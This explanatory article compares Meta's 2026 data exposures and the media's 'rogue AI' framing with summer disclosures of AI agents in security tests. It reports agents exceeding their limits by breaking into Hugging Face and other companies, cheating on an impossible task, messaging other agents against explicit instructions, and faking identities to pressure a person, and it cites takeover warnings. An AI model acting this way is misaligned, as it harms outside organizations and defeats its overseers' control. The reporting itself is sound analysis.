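In June 2026 Meta again exposed sensitive data to its own staff, and nobody blamed an AI agent. The incident is a useful comparison with March because the harm was similar but reporters had no agent to describe as rogue.

### The employee-tracking program in June

In April, Meta started the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and other activity on employees' computers to train its AI models. Most employees had to take part, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had said the data would be "tightly controlled". But on June 22, staff learned from a security notice that any employee could access some of it. The exposed material included private conversations, performance data and the full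 text of employees' AI prompts, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*.

The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* attributes the June exposure to a permissions problem, not an outside attacker. The March exposure may also have been a permissions problem, but in that case an employee had acted on an agent's advice. The June incident therefore shows that sensitive data at Meta could be exposed to the wrong staff without such advice. It is unclear whether the two incidents had the same weakness, because nobody has published which setting was wrong in either case.

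The June exposure was apparently wider. Everyone at the company could reach the data, whereas nobody has reported how many people gained access in March. Yet Meta rated June SEV2, one level less severe than March, on a scale that Quartz (2026) described as running from 0 to 5, with 0 the most severe. March may have been rated more severe because it involved user data, while the June reports mention only employees' data, but Meta hasn't explained either rating. Quartz also reported that an employee's formal SEV complaint led to the pause. There is no comparable detail about who noticed the March exposure.

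Meta said it was pausing the program while it investigated, and that it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. That wording is more informative than its March statement that "no user data was mishandled", because it addresses whether staff opened the data and shows that the answer could change.

None of the June headlines examined here used the word "rogue". They named Meta or its program, as in Ticong's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (2026) and Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Landymore covered both incidents for Futurism, with a March headline about a "Rogue AI Agent" and a June headline saying that the program "Just Blew Up in Its Face in Spectacular Fashion". The June headline is hardly gentler, but it blames something Meta had chosen to do. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Meta Pauses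 AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak*, refers to "a security lapse", whereas the March summary called the agent rogue.

Coverage may have differed partly because employees already hated the tracking program, which gave writers an obvious target. Still, an agent's involvement in March seems to have drawn attention away from access controls, which reporters focused on in June.

### Break-ins during security tests

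AI companies test whether their models can find and exploit security flaws, usually by giving them practice targets in an isolated environment. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models in such tests had broken into real organizations' systems.

OpenAI's case was the largest. Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board between July 8 and 13, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR read the agents' messages and found that some had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. Hugging Face said the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

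Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta's disclosure came on August 5 or 6, depending on the account. Irregular, an outside testing company, had accidentally left Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model with internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. *Meta discloses another AI model that went rogue* (Tilo, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model also altered the other company's systems.

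The causes differed. Tilo wrote that configuration errors had given Meta's and Anthropic's models unintended internet access, whereas an OpenAI agent had used an unknown vulnerability to break out. Irregular told Reuters that the Meta incident was not a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action. Irregular had reason to play the incident down, but its description fits a model that already had an open connection.

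The table compares these cases with the forum incident.

| Incident | Who acted | Who carried out the harmful step | Outsiders affected | What the company admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March | An agent that posted wrong advice and an employee who followed it | The employee | No outside organization reported, but staff could reach user data | The incident and the wrong advice, but not any mishandling of user data |
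| OpenAI, July | About 700 agents | The agents | Hugging Face, at least | "Dangerous actions that no human directed" |
| Anthropic, July | Claude models | The models | Three organizations | Its own review had found the break-ins |
| Meta, August | Muse Spark 1.1 | The model | One unnamed company | The model exploited a flaw after a testing partner's misconfiguration |

People made mistakes in both Meta incidents, but a person took the harmful step in March, while in August the model took it after a person's mistake made that possible. Clayton, the Meta spokesperson, could argue in March that the agent had only answered a question. Meta couldn't use that defense in August, and its statement said that the model had exploited the flaw.

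Both times, though, Meta publicly pointed to a mistake by someone other than the company. Clayton faulted the engineer for not making other checks, and in August Meta cited Irregular's misconfiguration. Both explanations may well be accurate, but they leave out what Meta could have done, such as watching the test as it ran. Meta learned of the August break-in only when Irregular told it, according to a statement quoted in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026).

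An outside victim also changes what the public can reasonably expect. Meta could close the March exposure by itself, and any harm to users depended on what its own staff had done with the data. The company that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into had no part in the test. Meta promised "a full retrospective" on that incident, but had not promised one in its published statements about March.

### How the headlines counted

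The August break-ins were much more serious than an unapproved forum post, but the word "rogue" was no more common in the headlines. Five of eleven English and French headlines about Meta's disclosure used it, compared with nine of sixteen in March. Both samples are small, so the difference means little.

The five headlines that use "rogue" include Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) and Gibson's *Another day, another rogue AI attack. This time from Meta* (2026). Ortutay's is an Associated Press story whose full headline ends with "adding to worries about bots going rogue". The six without the word include Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) and three headlines from Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC, all of which used a form of "hack". A French headline, *L'IA « Muse Spark » de Meta a exploité une faille de sécurité*,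 also mentions the configuration error.

The August headlines described what had happened better. Nine of the eleven mentioned hacking, an attack or the exploitation of a flaw, so readers could tell what the model had done even if they didn't understand "rogue". Most of the March headlines mentioned an alert, an incident or an exposure without explaining how an agent had caused it.

Osmonbekov's headline in Fortune called Meta the third major AI lab "to admit its agents have gone rogue". That count leaves out the March incident. If an unapproved post counts as going rogue, Meta was the first of the three, because it confirmed the forum incident about four months before OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures. The article supports a narrower count that the headline doesn't specify, since it covers "unexpected autonomous behavior during cybersecurity testing" and the forum agent was doing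 ordinary office work.

"Admit" is also too strong. Meta confirmed both incidents, but the word "rogue" doesn't appear in its quoted statements about either.

TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks to admit* (2026) used a similar count, but its full headline says the model "went rogue and hacked another company". That count correctly leaves out the March incident, because nobody hacked anything then. TechSpot had also called the forum agent "rogue" in June, so it has used the same word for bad advice and for a break-in.

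In Tilo's headline, *Meta discloses another AI model that went rogue*, "another" refers to other companies' models, although a reader who remembered March would probably think of the forum agent. The article lists the incident alongside disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't mention March. Gibson's "This time from Meta" likewise makes more sense if the earlier attacks came from somebody else.

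These headlines could mislead readers in August into thinking either that Meta had never had a "rogue" agent before or that it had now disclosed two failures of the same kind.

### Senator Blunt Rochester's letter

On August 7 Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the Muse Spark incident. Blunt Rochester (2026) called the cases at the three companies "the first publicly confirmed instances" of frontier (most advanced) AI models autonomously launching unauthorized attacks on real people and companies. The letter doesn't mention the March incident.

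That omission is reasonable, because the forum agent attacked nobody and the employee who exposed the data meant no harm. The letter does ask whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorized access to the internet or external systems, but Meta could truthfully answer without mentioning the forum incident, because the forum and the data were inside the company.

Some of the other questions would have suited March just as well. Blunt Rochester asked for:

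- a time-stamped account from the model's first anomalous action to the repair,
- the full instructions given to the model,
- an explanation of whether Meta's staff had followed its internal approval procedures, and
- a list of the changes Meta had made as a result.

The answers would fill some of the main gaps in the public account of the March incident, but nobody is known to have asked Meta such a list of questions about it.

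In her letter, Blunt Rochester combined two explanations of the summer incidents. She described "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior", which implies that the models meant harm. But she also called misconfigured tests "unacceptable" and asked whether the design of the tests had given the models incentives to behave as they did. She asked Meta to describe the model's apparent objectives and explain how the company had established them. It was premature to call the behavior "malicious" without that answer. She requested a written reply by September 7.

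### Bad tests or a warning?

The summer incidents renewed the March argument about whether to blame the software or the people around it, with more at stake. On Christiane Amanpour's program on September 3, Hari Sreenivasan interviewed Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, about the OpenAI case. PBS published the interview as *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026).

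Khlaaf called it "really problematic" to say that agents were going rogue, scheming or cheating. In Khlaaf's account, OpenAI built agents to attack computer systems, gave them attack tools and an impossible task, and put them in an insecure environment without monitoring. The agents then pursued their objective. Khlaaf also thought the "rogue" story suited OpenAI because it excused the company while making its models seem powerful. Slashdot readers had suspected the same motive in March.

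Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Maundrill that people had given Meta's AI "internet access, tools and an objective", and warned against assuming that it had decided to become a criminal. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said that Meta's model "didn't need to be clever". Goller thought the run of similar disclosures was either a stunt or a sign that the companies hadn't paid enough attention during testing. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that the companies' failure to monitor their models in real time was surprising.

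Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the OpenAI incident, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Khlaaf objected that METR had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and had speculated from too little information.

Tim Hudson, president of OpenSSL, which provides software for secure communications, saw "a recurring pattern" in which companies give autonomous systems an objective, internet access and too much authority, and find out afterwards what the systems have done. He was warning about autonomy, but he blamed the people who grant it.

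Khlaaf's account of the cause is convincing but incomplete. If OpenAI had isolated and watched the agents properly, it would probably have stopped them early. But poor security explains how agents could reach Hugging Face better than it explains why so many of them tried. Another difficult case came from the UK's AI Security Institute in the same week as Meta's disclosure. The institute had intentionally given the models in its tests internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain why one agent created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code, as Ortutay reported. The institute had also turned off some safeguards against misuse.

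Wang and colleagues tested part of the question by simulating the start of the OpenAI incident. They ran 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which couldn't finish their task because another agent held the key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board that nobody had assigned to the agents, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Changing one line of configuration determined whether any agents posted, which supports Khlaaf's emphasis on the environment.

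In another version of the experiment, the researchers told agents not to message other workers, and 39 of the 50 stuck agents posted anyway. That is "rogue" in the stronger sense, unlike anything reported about Meta's forum agent. This version also included a sentence about scoring, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the first one. The simulation stopped at the message board and didn't reproduce the break-in.

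The March incident looks fairly ordinary beside those in the wider study. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents in which agents caused harm or gave an attacker what they wanted. Of the 72 eligible cases with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The agents in those cases were doing their assigned tasks but missed an everyday hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. The researchers attributed only 7 of the 72 to an agent disregarding an explicit rule, and 21 to "unchecked authority", meaning high-impact actions for which a person would normally need confirmation or face a limit. The forum post is closest to that last group, though few people would have considered a forum reply high-impact.

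Wang and colleagues also warn that a headline can attribute people's mistakes to an agent. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The March headlines were less wrong, since Meta's agent did post the bad advice. The researchers had to correct 76 of their 253 incident records after checking the most detailed sources they could find. Nobody can fully check the March incident this way while Meta's incident report remains private.

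### How people refer to March now

By early December 2026, Meta had apparently published no retrospective on the March incident and made no further statement about it, and no regulator had announced a finding. The full retrospective Meta promised in August didn't seem to have appeared either.

Officials have taken more interest in other agents. Wang and colleagues report that the Australian government opened an investigation in September after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references a BBC headline about an Australian government website, which began "Rogue OpenAI agent". In November, MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported an inquiry led by Montana's attorney general. The inquiry concerns Muse, the consumer agent Meta launched in September, not the forum agent.

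Muse had already caused trouble inside the company. In September, Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Meta had initially rated a flaw in Muse SEV2. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) then described "unbidden actions" that had unnerved Meta's employees. These included sending users chats that seemed meant for other people. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) reports that an employee asking about weather and tides for fishing received two bank balances.

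A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said Muse appeared to be making such things up because of built-in prompts meant to keep users engaged. If so, the bank balances weren't leaked data. That doesn't explain every complaint. Muse also reminded an employee to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A Meta spokesperson said Android users can choose to give apps access to their notifications.

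A message nobody asked for is close to what Mann meant by "rogue" in March, when the agent acted without approval, but Reuters called the Muse problems "mishaps" in its headline. A consumer app with a fuzzy mascot, even one that more than 10 million people had downloaded, may sound less like a rogue agent than an unnamed internal tool does.

Later articles that do mention the March incident tend to call the agent "rogue" and leave out the employee. In its June article on the tracking program, TechSpot wrote that "a rogue AI agent triggered a significant internal alert", and listed this alongside a flaw in Meta's chatbot that had let attackers take over Instagram accounts. The quoted statement is accurate in the weakest sense of "rogue", but anyone who read it after August could easily imagine a break-in.

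The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page lists the August disclosure separately from the March Meta case, as Incident 1649. The title refers to a model that exploited a vulnerability in a "Real Third-Party Service" but does not call the model rogue. As with the March case, the database appears to use the date of the news, August 5, as the date of the incident.
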